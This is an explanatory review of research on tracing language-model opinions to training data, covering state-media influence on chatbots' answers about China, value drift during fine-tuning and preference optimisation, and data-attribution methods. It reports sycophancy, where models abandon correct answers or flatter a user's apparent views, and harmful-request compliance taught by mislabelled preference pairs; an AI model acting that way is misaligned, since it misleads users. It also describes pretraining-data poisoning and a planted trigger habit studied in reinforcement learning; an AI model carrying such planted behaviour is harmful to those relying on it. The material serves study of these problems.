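Training only on text from before a certain year removes everything people wrote later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists two larger projects. Ranke-4B has models with four billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. A third project, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930.

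Researchers could ask such models whether women should have the vote, which was contested in Britain in 1913, and compare the answers across cutoffs. The available results are about abilities rather than opinions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well models predict text from before and after their cutoffs, and TypewriterLM's base model needs 30% more bits per byte for the later text. The research questions Willison quotes from Talkie's developers are about predicting events, making inventions and learning to program.

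A clear difference in stance between a 1913 model and a 1946 model would be hard to trace to particular documents, because the later corpus adds two world wars and decades of argument on many subjects. A 1913 model also would not represent the public of 1913. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* observes that the personas Talkie produces, such as physicians, journalists and gentlemen, match the well-off, literate people who got into print.

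### From a class of documents to a single one

All these experiments trace a change to a class of documents. The smallest sets, the 100 passages in the animal welfare experiment, come to about 14,000 characters each, and even there the effect is traced only to the whole set. In principle, researchers could find a single responsible document by splitting a set in half, retraining without one half, and repeating the process on whichever half mattered.

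Tice and colleagues had about 7.5 million aligned documents, so this search would take 23 rounds and cost about $800,000 at one training run per round. It would probably fail in the first round. The models' misalignment rates approached their final level early in midtraining, which suggests that far fewer documents would have been enough. Removing either half would then change very little, so the researchers would not know which half to search next.

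## State media, from training corpus to chatbot answers

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude without a set of documents, or even search the text these models learned from. Researchers therefore have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence to trace a commercial chatbot's opinions. The fullest attempt so far is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers try to connect favourable answers about China's government to state-coordinated media, their term for news text that a government scripts or curates.

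One of the paper's six studies searches an open corpus, another trains an open-weight model, and four test commercial models. The researchers accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

The collection of state-coordinated media has two parts. The larger one contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that, according to an earlier study by some of the same researchers, followed a script from the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

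Waight and colleagues compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They measured overlap by the five-word sequences that two documents share. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

If a news article has 400 sequences, a web page has 900, and they share 120, the pair scores 120 / 600, or 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

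About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Official wording evidently spreads across the Chinese internet through copying, so a developer who blocked every known government and news site would still keep most of the matching documents.

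Most matches are partial, often because a web page combines several unrelated items. As with any phrase search, a match also doesn't show which side the page takes.

The paper reports about 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because the matches include passages copied anywhere on the web, while the Wikipedia count includes only pages from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

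### Phrases that closed models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have trained on the pages in CulturaX. To test whether the companies' models were trained on state-coordinated media, Waight and colleagues used memorisation, the tendency of language models to reproduce text that occurred often in training. They chose 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and about as many that are typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each sequence and compared its continuation with the real ending.

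The comparison used edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Dividing this by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.4 counted as memorised. A 20-character ending could therefore contain up to seven errors and still count as memorised.

Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The researchers picked phrases that a model would be likely to memorise, so these rates don't measure how much of all state media the models memorised. A phrase that a model failed to complete may still have been in its training data, since models memorise only a small part of their training data.

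One objection is that many of the phrases are slogans, which a model could have picked up from almost any writing on Chinese politics. The memorised ones include strings about the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". Waight and colleagues reply that, by their estimate, the state phrases are harder to predict than the comparison phrases. They also ran a stricter test on 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. They took three consecutive sentences at random from each article and gave the models the first half of that passage.

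This produced 50 successful completions of 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the completions, a success rate of 0.4%. Some completions are weak evidence that a model trained on the article. Several models completed Xi Jinping's messages of condolence after a plane fire in Moscow and an explosion in Beirut, but the two messages have nearly the same wording, so a model that knew the formula could complete either without having seen the article. Other completions are more convincing. Claude 3 Opus continued a passage about the loyalty of legal officials without an error, and three models gave the exact interest rates that China's central bank set in May 2015. The models therefore very likely trained on some official articles or copies of them, but the completions don't show whether those articles affected the models' answers.

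### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To measure the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued training the open-weight Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 documents. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other news from state-controlled media (matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length), and a third on general Chinese web text. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions. For each of 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with that of a model that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the one more favourable to China's government.

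If the extra training had no effect, each version would win about half the comparisons. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model won nearly 80% of them. The other two corpora also raised the rate, but by less.

A win rate measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. A model whose tone became slightly warmer on every question would have a 100% win rate. But in the published examples, the answer to at least one question reversed. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered no and called China a democracy. The version trained on other state news also answered no but described the system as a hybrid, and the version trained on general web text still called China autocratic.

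The matched news is the most useful control because it covers similar events and differs mainly in whether the government wrote the script. Both sets come from state-controlled outlets, so the gap between them probably understates the full effect of state control.

Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese, and so almost no state-coordinated media. This makes the effect of the added articles easier to isolate, but harder to generalise to a commercial model, where 6,400 articles would be a much smaller share of the Chinese text. General web text also made the answers more favourable, so part of the shift may come from training on Chinese text of any kind.

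Waight and colleagues point out another difference from commercial training. Their model was trained on the scripted articles after everything else except the fine-tuning data, and late examples probably have more influence than early ones. They therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles what companies do. They also repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 and with the fine-tuning instructions translated into Chinese.

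The scripted news changed answers most when the question was in Chinese, though it also changed answers in English. Among languages other than Chinese, the effect was strongest in Japanese and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

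Waight and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. They asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was originally in Chinese. On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%.

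The paper treats 52.8% as no different from guessing, but its supplement shows that the questions about other countries tended to fall into two groups. On some, most assistants found the Chinese answer more favourable, and on others, most found the English one more favourable. The prompt language therefore seems to matter for other countries too, but in opposite directions that cancel out in the average.

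A larger test, which used language models as judges, is consistent with this. On questions about China, the judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. A check against human labels left these results largely unchanged. Answers to Chinese prompts were also usually more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

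The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The difference therefore isn't limited to questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?", but this result doesn't show what causes it. Half of the political requests sampled from WildChat asked for a text, such as a school essay, which suggests that opinion questions are only part of the exposure.

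### Other reasons for the difference

People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model trained on their honest opinions would also give more favourable answers in Chinese. Waight and colleagues say their main task is to separate this general sentiment from state intervention. Their best evidence is that scripted news changed Llama's answers more than general Chinese text did.

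That result shows that a scripted article has more effect than an average web page, but not that scripted articles explain most of the difference in ChatGPT. For every Chinese document in CulturaX that matches state-coordinated media, about 60 don't, and those 60 could have a larger combined effect even if each has much less influence. The argument for scripted articles as the main cause is stronger for questions about leaders and institutions, because the ratio is only about three to one for the keyword with the highest match rate.

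The state also shapes general sentiment in Chinese text by censoring criticism. This is a problem for every method of tracing opinions to documents, because an article that a censor deleted, or that nobody dared to write, has no gradient and no influence score. Retraining a model without the scripted articles wouldn't restore the missing criticism, so it would measure only part of the effect of state control.

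Post-training is another possible cause. If developers train their models to discuss authoritarian governments critically, and do so mostly in English, that training may carry over only weakly to Chinese. Testing this would require the base models, which the companies don't release. Waight and colleagues note that developers could remove the difference between languages with enough fine-tuning, though they argue that this would hide the underlying influence without removing it. The developer can also matter more than the prompt language. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's in 99% of comparisons, in both English and Chinese. The comparison can't separate the effects of DeepSeek's training data from those of its post-training.

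The language of a question also gives a model information about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adjust their political answers to the user's apparent views, and a model could treat a question in Chinese as a sign that the user would welcome praise of China. Researchers could test this by asking questions in English and stating that the user lives in China.

### Thirty-seven countries

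The sixth study partly answers these objections. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy affects much of the text in that language. China isn't among them. The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

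The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in its national language. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language.

If models were less critical outside English, the difference would appear for Denmark as well as for Turkmenistan. The pattern also didn't extend to questions about the United States and China in the same languages, so it doesn't reflect a generally positive tone in, say, Turkmen. English post-training alone is an unlikely explanation, because the results were similar with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. An explanation based on pleasing the user would have to assume that models predict that Turkmen speakers, but not Danish speakers, want praise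 of their government.

The study shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in ways such as wealth and the amount of text online, and any of these differences could affect how a model writes about them. The researchers name two main limits of their work as a whole. They captured only part of the state's direct intervention in Chinese media and almost none of its indirect effects. Their experiments also cannot show how a commercial model would answer if it had never trained on the products of state media control.

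A more direct test would be to replace the 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX with other Chinese text on the same subjects, retrain a model, and see whether the difference between its Chinese and English answers shrinks.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

The commercial models in the paper date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers summarise their work and report the same pattern in a new comparison of 38 countries using GPT-5.5. Messing, one of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the newer models. He adds that they all still answer more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

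The newer models also complete far more of the state phrases. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so this doesn't show that developers now use more state media. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers are strongly favourable to China in both languages, and Messing found official stock phrases in the English ones.

Good Authority describes this as a rerun of all the analyses, but the *Nature* paper lists only the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the comparison of countries. That list omits the Llama experiment, the only study that changed a model's training data. The new results therefore show that the pattern has lasted, but they don't add to the evidence about its cause.

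The researchers have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though they expect some to try. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) finds that text planted on public websites could reach pretraining corpora.

### State media from 136 countries

The press freedom comparison assumes that state media make up a noticeable part of the text in each language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, provide some of the missing counts. They searched for the web addresses of state media outlets in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl, and extracted 118 million articles. Their definition is broader than state-coordinated media because it includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They used labels from an outside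 database, State Media Monitor, to identify which outlets a government controls.

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Controlled outlets as a share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media supply 8.3% of pages in Turkmen, one of the languages in the press freedom comparison, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. Waight and colleagues found a higher share for Chinese, 1.64%, but they also count copied text elsewhere, which makes up most of their matches, while Li and colleagues count only pages on the outlets' own sites. If official text spreads in a similar way in other languages, the shares in the table underestimate its full reach.

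In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Most of the recent change occurred because independent outlets began to block web crawlers. These figures apply the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

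Li and colleagues tested the effect of retrieving state media articles rather than training a model on them. In retrieval, a program searches a collection for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The researchers asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When a model received articles from one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly with English-language articles aimed at foreign readers. Retrieving state media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 settings and raised it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight settings.

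The models in this test are old, and the researchers haven't yet repeated it on newer ones. Many chatbots also now search the web before they answer, so an opinion may come from a page the model has just read. In that case, removing the page from the training corpus wouldn't change the answer.

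## Opinions that enter during post-training

Waight and colleagues couldn't tell whether a commercial chatbot's view of China's government came from pretraining or post-training, because the companies don't release checkpoints from between the stages. Fully open models come with those checkpoints, so researchers can compare them.

### Comparing checkpoints

Suppose a model's stance score on rent caps is 0.10 after pretraining, 0.15 after midtraining, 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.62 after preference optimisation. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, so a researcher can start with the example conversations from that stage instead of billions of web pages.

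The comparison doesn't show which conversations mattered, or even whether any of them concerned housing. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions directly, and this alone could bring out a view that the model had learned from web pages but rarely expressed. The score would then jump during fine-tuning even though the model had learned the view in pretraining. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning without the housing conversations.

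Most early work on the opinions of tuned models didn't compare training stages. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is one of several studies that compared finished models with opinion surveys. Such comparisons can show whose views a model's answers resemble, but not when the resemblance arose. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues make this criticism in *Value Drifts* (2025) and instead follow models through post-training.

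They started from four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with three to eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and they used about 256,000 of them. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, and they used about 47,000 of these.

To measure stances, the researchers asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model wrote five replies to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over all the replies on a topic. The drift is the change in this average from the start to the end of a training stage. If the average probability of a neutral reply about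 immigration rises from 0.40 to 0.78, the drift is 0.38.

### Fine-tuning on neutral and supportive replies

Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38, and that probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability by only 0.01 but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

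These changes match the datasets. GPT-4o labelled 72% of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions as neutral, and 67% of the related Alpaca examples as supportive. Bhatia and colleagues checked 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. Much of the neutrality therefore came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the WildChat responses and often declined to take sides. Researchers can't trace that neutrality any further, as with the text that Gemini wrote for Olmo 3's midtraining.

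Alpaca's effect may not be a political opinion either. Its examples were mostly supportive on topics as different as immigration and the death penalty, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that machine-written instruction data tends to be too agreeable. A model that learned to speak well of whatever the user mentions would also score as supporting immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is the main source of a model's values. Their experiments support this only for post-training, since they didn't vary the pretraining data. A base model may also ramble instead of answering, so some of the change during fine-tuning comes from learning to answer at all. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on most issues.

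### The same preferences under three algorithms

In preference optimisation, the model trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues trained their fine-tuned models on two widely used sets of pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and report little or no change in stance. But two of the three algorithms they tried on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.20 and 0.27, more than the 0.15 by which Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

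They think the effect is generally weak because the two replies in a pair seldom take different sides. Most pairs differ in length, tone or style. When both replies favour immigration, choosing the better-written one teaches a model little about immigration.

To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supporting reply was always the chosen one, and in the other the opposing reply was. They then trained on each version with three algorithms:

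- PPO first trains a reward model, which learns from the pairs to give replies a score. The language model then writes its own replies, and training favours those with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.
- DPO trains on the pairs directly. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against the fine-tuned model.
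- SimPO also trains on the pairs directly but doesn't refer back to the fine-tuned model. It compares the average log probability per token of the two replies and aims for a fixed margin between them.

The DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new / old probability of chosen reply) − ln(new / old probability of rejected reply)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. At the start the new and old probabilities are equal, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the chosen reply becomes twice as probable and the rejected reply half as probable, the bracket is 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

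The table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed in the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Topic and chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
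| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

With the same pairs, DPO turned the model almost completely against abortion, and PPO and SimPO left its stance where it was.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the algorithms' formulas, but the settings differed too. DPO ran with a learning rate, or step size, 20 times as large as that of PPO and SimPO. The researchers varied the penalty in PPO, β in DPO and the margin in SimPO, but they report no comparison at equal learning rates. The ranking also depends on the starting model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and DPO by only 0.26. (The paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models here, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

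Another study suggests that SimPO isn't weak in general. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trained Olmo 3 on its own preference data with DPO and six alternatives, including SimPO. They measured sycophancy as the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. All six alternatives raised it at least as much as DPO did.

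A training pair's counterfactual influence depends on the training run as well as the pair's text. An essay against abortion could have a large influence in one run and almost none in another that used the same data. A claim that certain examples caused an opinion should therefore state the algorithm, its settings and the starting checkpoint.

The weak effect of ordinary pairs also limits what a count of partisan documents can show. Ceron and colleagues found over four times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's preference set. Under DPO, the effect on the model's opinions depends on whether the chosen replies lean further left than the rejected ones, which a count of documents doesn't measure.

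### When a disposition forms

Sycophancy affects stance scores because models adjust their political answers to whoever seems to be asking. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) traced sycophancy through 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each running from a model's early training to its release. Of these checkpoints, 504 are from pretraining.

Each test gave the model a short account of something a person had done, followed by a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" that the researchers had written as the model's reply. A user then disagreed with the verdict. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after this objection than after a neutral remark.

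In most lineages, models already dropped the verdict before post-training. In the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the extra probability of dropping it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the training mix began to include instructions. Between the base model and the released model, the extra probability typically changed by only 0.11, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

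Post-training determined which questions a model gives way on under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in each released model from its earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how those checkpoints answered without pressure. Using the base model's pattern typically reduced the remaining prediction error by 3%. For six released models that shared a base with others, using the pattern from the checkpoint after preference optimisation reduced it by 85% to 98%, while using the pattern from another model trained from the same base reduced it by at most 44%.

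An average over many questions can stay the same through a training stage that changes the answers to individual questions. A researcher who finds the same overall political lean before and after fine-tuning can't conclude that the model's view on rent caps came from pretraining, and needs to compare its scores on rent caps specifically.

Tracing an opinion to a stage of post-training also requires a suitable test. Blank and colleagues studied the same seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that it gave up correct factual answers in 12% of cases after fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimisation. In Huang and Cai's moral test, the released Instruct model gave way somewhat less than the base model. Both results may be right, since the studies used different questions and starting points, but they would lead a researcher to different datasets. Huang and Cai add that the data, training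 objective and length of training all change between public checkpoints, so they can tell when a change happened but not what caused it.

### Probes for preference pairs

Once a stage is known, researchers still have to find the examples within it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for the DPO stage of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which used 378,341 preference pairs. Their method compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, instead of gradients:

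1. Find a prompt to which the model replies differently before and after DPO.
2. Feed both replies through the model from before DPO, and average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each reply. Subtract the old reply's average from the new one's. The result is a direction that represents the change in behavior.
3. Do the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected reply's average from the chosen one's.
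4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their direction and the behavior's direction.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (1, 2) for a refusal and (3, 2) for a reply that complies. The behavior's direction is the difference between them, (2, 0). A training pair in which the chosen reply complies and the rejected one refuses might have a direction of (3, 1), which gives a similarity of 0.95. If the labels were swapped, the similarity would be −0.95.

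As with contrasting "agree" and "disagree", subtracting one reply from the other cancels much of the topic, because both replies answer the same prompt.

Researchers can find learned behaviors without knowing in advance what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri compared a random sample of user prompts with a random sample of training pairs and grouped those with similar scores. One group showed that DPO had taught the model to bold titles, and another showed that it had taught the model to give longer replies to greetings such as "Hi". A third group contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and obeyed afterwards. The matching training pairs were mislabeled, with a harmful reply chosen over a refusal.

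They studied the harmful replies further and found that the model was more likely to comply when the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". They averaged the directions from 150 such prompts, ranked all the training pairs, removed or relabelled the top-ranked pairs, and repeated the DPO stage. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on 120 test prompts. With the data unchanged, it was 7.6%.

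| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity ratings by a language model | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest cut harmful replies by 63%, and swapping the chosen and rejected replies in those pairs cut harmful replies by 78%. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful replies by about a third, so part of the 78% reduction does not depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping the probe's pairs led to 67% fewer harmful replies than swapping random ones. Swapping that many pairs also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever method was used to choose them.

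With 3,000 pairs, LESS and the toxicity ratings both did better than the probe, so a researcher who wants a short list of the most responsible examples might prefer them. Each condition had only one trained model, and the uncertainty estimates cover only the test prompts, so LESS's odd rise from 3.1% to 5.8% may partly reflect variation between training runs.

The probe's clearest advantage is its low cost. Ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on one H100 processor, or about $30, compared with 128 hours and $320 for LESS. The toxicity ratings cost about $500. The comparison doesn't include a full influence function, which would estimate the Hessian, since LESS leaves it out.

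Nobody has yet reported using the probe on a political stance. Researchers could build the direction from replies for and against rent caps. But if both replies in most pairs take the same side, as Bhatia and colleagues found for two common datasets, the method may find few relevant pairs.

### When no small set of examples is responsible

Blank and colleagues tried the probe on the rise in sycophancy in Olmo 3. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs had little effect on it. They also searched the data for conversations in which a user corrects the model on a fact and found only 11, none of them sycophantic.

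The pairs were nevertheless responsible. In about half of them, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen reply and a small, much less sycophantic one wrote the rejected reply. Training on this half raised the rate to 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%, lower than before DPO. The influence was spread too thinly across the set for a ranking of pairs to isolate it.

Xiao and Aranguri's results similarly suggest that the model that wrote a set of replies may be a better unit for tracing than a single reply. Twenty language models had written the replies in their data, and some were overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs. Removing everything from the four most overrepresented models cut harmful replies to 2.3%, and to 1.2% with a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 prompts separately.

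Xiao and Aranguri haven't tested the probe on supervised fine-tuning, where examples don't come in pairs. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) offer a method for that stage in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They took one training step on each of 200 example conversations and measured how it changed a simple linear model of when Llama refuses a request. The linear model approximated Llama's refusal behavior poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions were correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

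### Text that the model writes for itself

In reinforcement learning, the training text doesn't exist until training begins. The model writes several replies, called rollouts, to a prompt. A reward function scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

GRPO, a common algorithm, compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

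If four replies receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The best reply has an advantage of 1.73, so it becomes more probable, and the other three have −0.58 each. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the model.

Suppose a model supports rent caps in six replies out of ten, and a reward model scores those replies slightly higher because they sound more sympathetic. After many rounds of training, nine replies out of ten support rent caps. The model wrote the replies it was trained on, so that stage's data contains no outside essay to find. The preference pairs used to train the reward model may be responsible, and so may the pretraining text that made the replies possible. Some rewards are rules, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct, and aren't learned from documents.

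The definition of a leave-one-out effect also no longer applies, because it requires the other training data to stay the same. Leaving out one rollout changes the model slightly, so the model writes different rollouts for the rest of the run.

### A planted habit in reinforcement learning

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used a set of tools called BehaviorTrace to test attribution on a behavior with a known cause. Nautiyal first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on ten examples of the behavior, which was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". A correct attribution would identify the rollouts that had earned the bonus.

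These rollouts did have an effect. In an earlier, similar experiment, leaving them out lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 15 to 35 percentage points in three training runs. Leaving out the same number of random rollouts changed nothing.

Ranking by gradient similarity to the behavior was no better at finding them than ranking by gradient size alone. Similarity was right 38% to 42% of the time and size 39% to 42%, compared with about 9% for a random ranking. GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ, and the bonus created such differences, so large gradients indicated when the bonus was active. Among the steps in which the model was learning, no method did noticeably better than chance. Nautiyal acknowledges that the test made this failure inevitable, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

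Nautiyal then generated new rollouts, because the training logs hadn't kept the text of the originals, and computed a separate gradient for each. The task was to rank a reply with "QZXBT" above one without it. By this point most replies contained the word, so those without it were unusual for the model, and ranking replies by the probability the model assigned them worked at least as well as using the gradients.

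After correcting for this, gradient similarity ranked the right reply higher in 49%, 62% and 63% of comparisons in the three runs, where chance is 50%. A fresh set of replies from the second model lowered its apparently successful 62% to 53%, which is no better than chance. Panda and colleagues had seen similar instability in ordinary training when they developed f-INE, but here the model was unchanged and only the replies were new.

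When Nautiyal used the gradient of only the "QZXBT" tokens instead of the whole reply, it pointed in a consistent direction in all three runs. This suggests scoring short passages rather than whole replies. However, a political stance is usually spread over a reply, with no single word that marks it. The experiment also tested only one model and one artificial habit, which a text search could have found almost as well.

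When a stance appears during reinforcement learning, the reward may be easier to examine than the rollouts. If the reward comes from a model, researchers can give that model pairs of replies that differ only in the side they take on an issue, such as rent caps, and check whether one side regularly scores higher. If one does, they can correct the scores, repeat the reinforcement learning and see whether the stance still appears.

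## Opinions learned from documents that do not state them

Olmo 3's preference pairs made the model more sycophantic, but Blank and colleagues could not find a small set of pairs responsible. Opinions can be similarly hard to trace at any stage of training. Thousands of documents may make the same case, so that no single one matters, or the documents that produce an opinion may never mention its subject.

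### When any thousand documents would do

Suppose that a corpus contains 10,000 essays making the same argument for rent caps, and that the model's stance score depends on how many of them, n, it trains on:

score = 0.6 × n / (n + 100)

The score is 0.594 with all 10,000 essays and 0.545 with any 1,000 of them, so a tenth of the essays produces over nine tenths of the effect.

| Essays removed | Stance score | Actual fall | Sum of the leave-one-out effects |
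|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000006 |
| 5,000 | 0.588 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 9,000 | 0.545 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| 9,900 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.594 | 0.006 |

Someone who measured every leave-one-out effect perfectly and added them up would get 0.006, about a hundredth of what the essays do together.

The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides the total among the essays by averaging each one's contribution over every possible order of adding the documents. These essays are interchangeable, so each gets 0.594 / 10,000, or about 0.00006. The shares add up to the total, but they no longer predict the effect of removing one essay.

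### Scoring groups of documents

Influence functions can score a group of training examples by adding up its members' scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression, a simple statistical model that is quick to retrain. They removed 1,700 different groups from each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. The predicted effects ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but were usually too small. They also constructed cases in which this pattern fails, so it may not carry over to language models.

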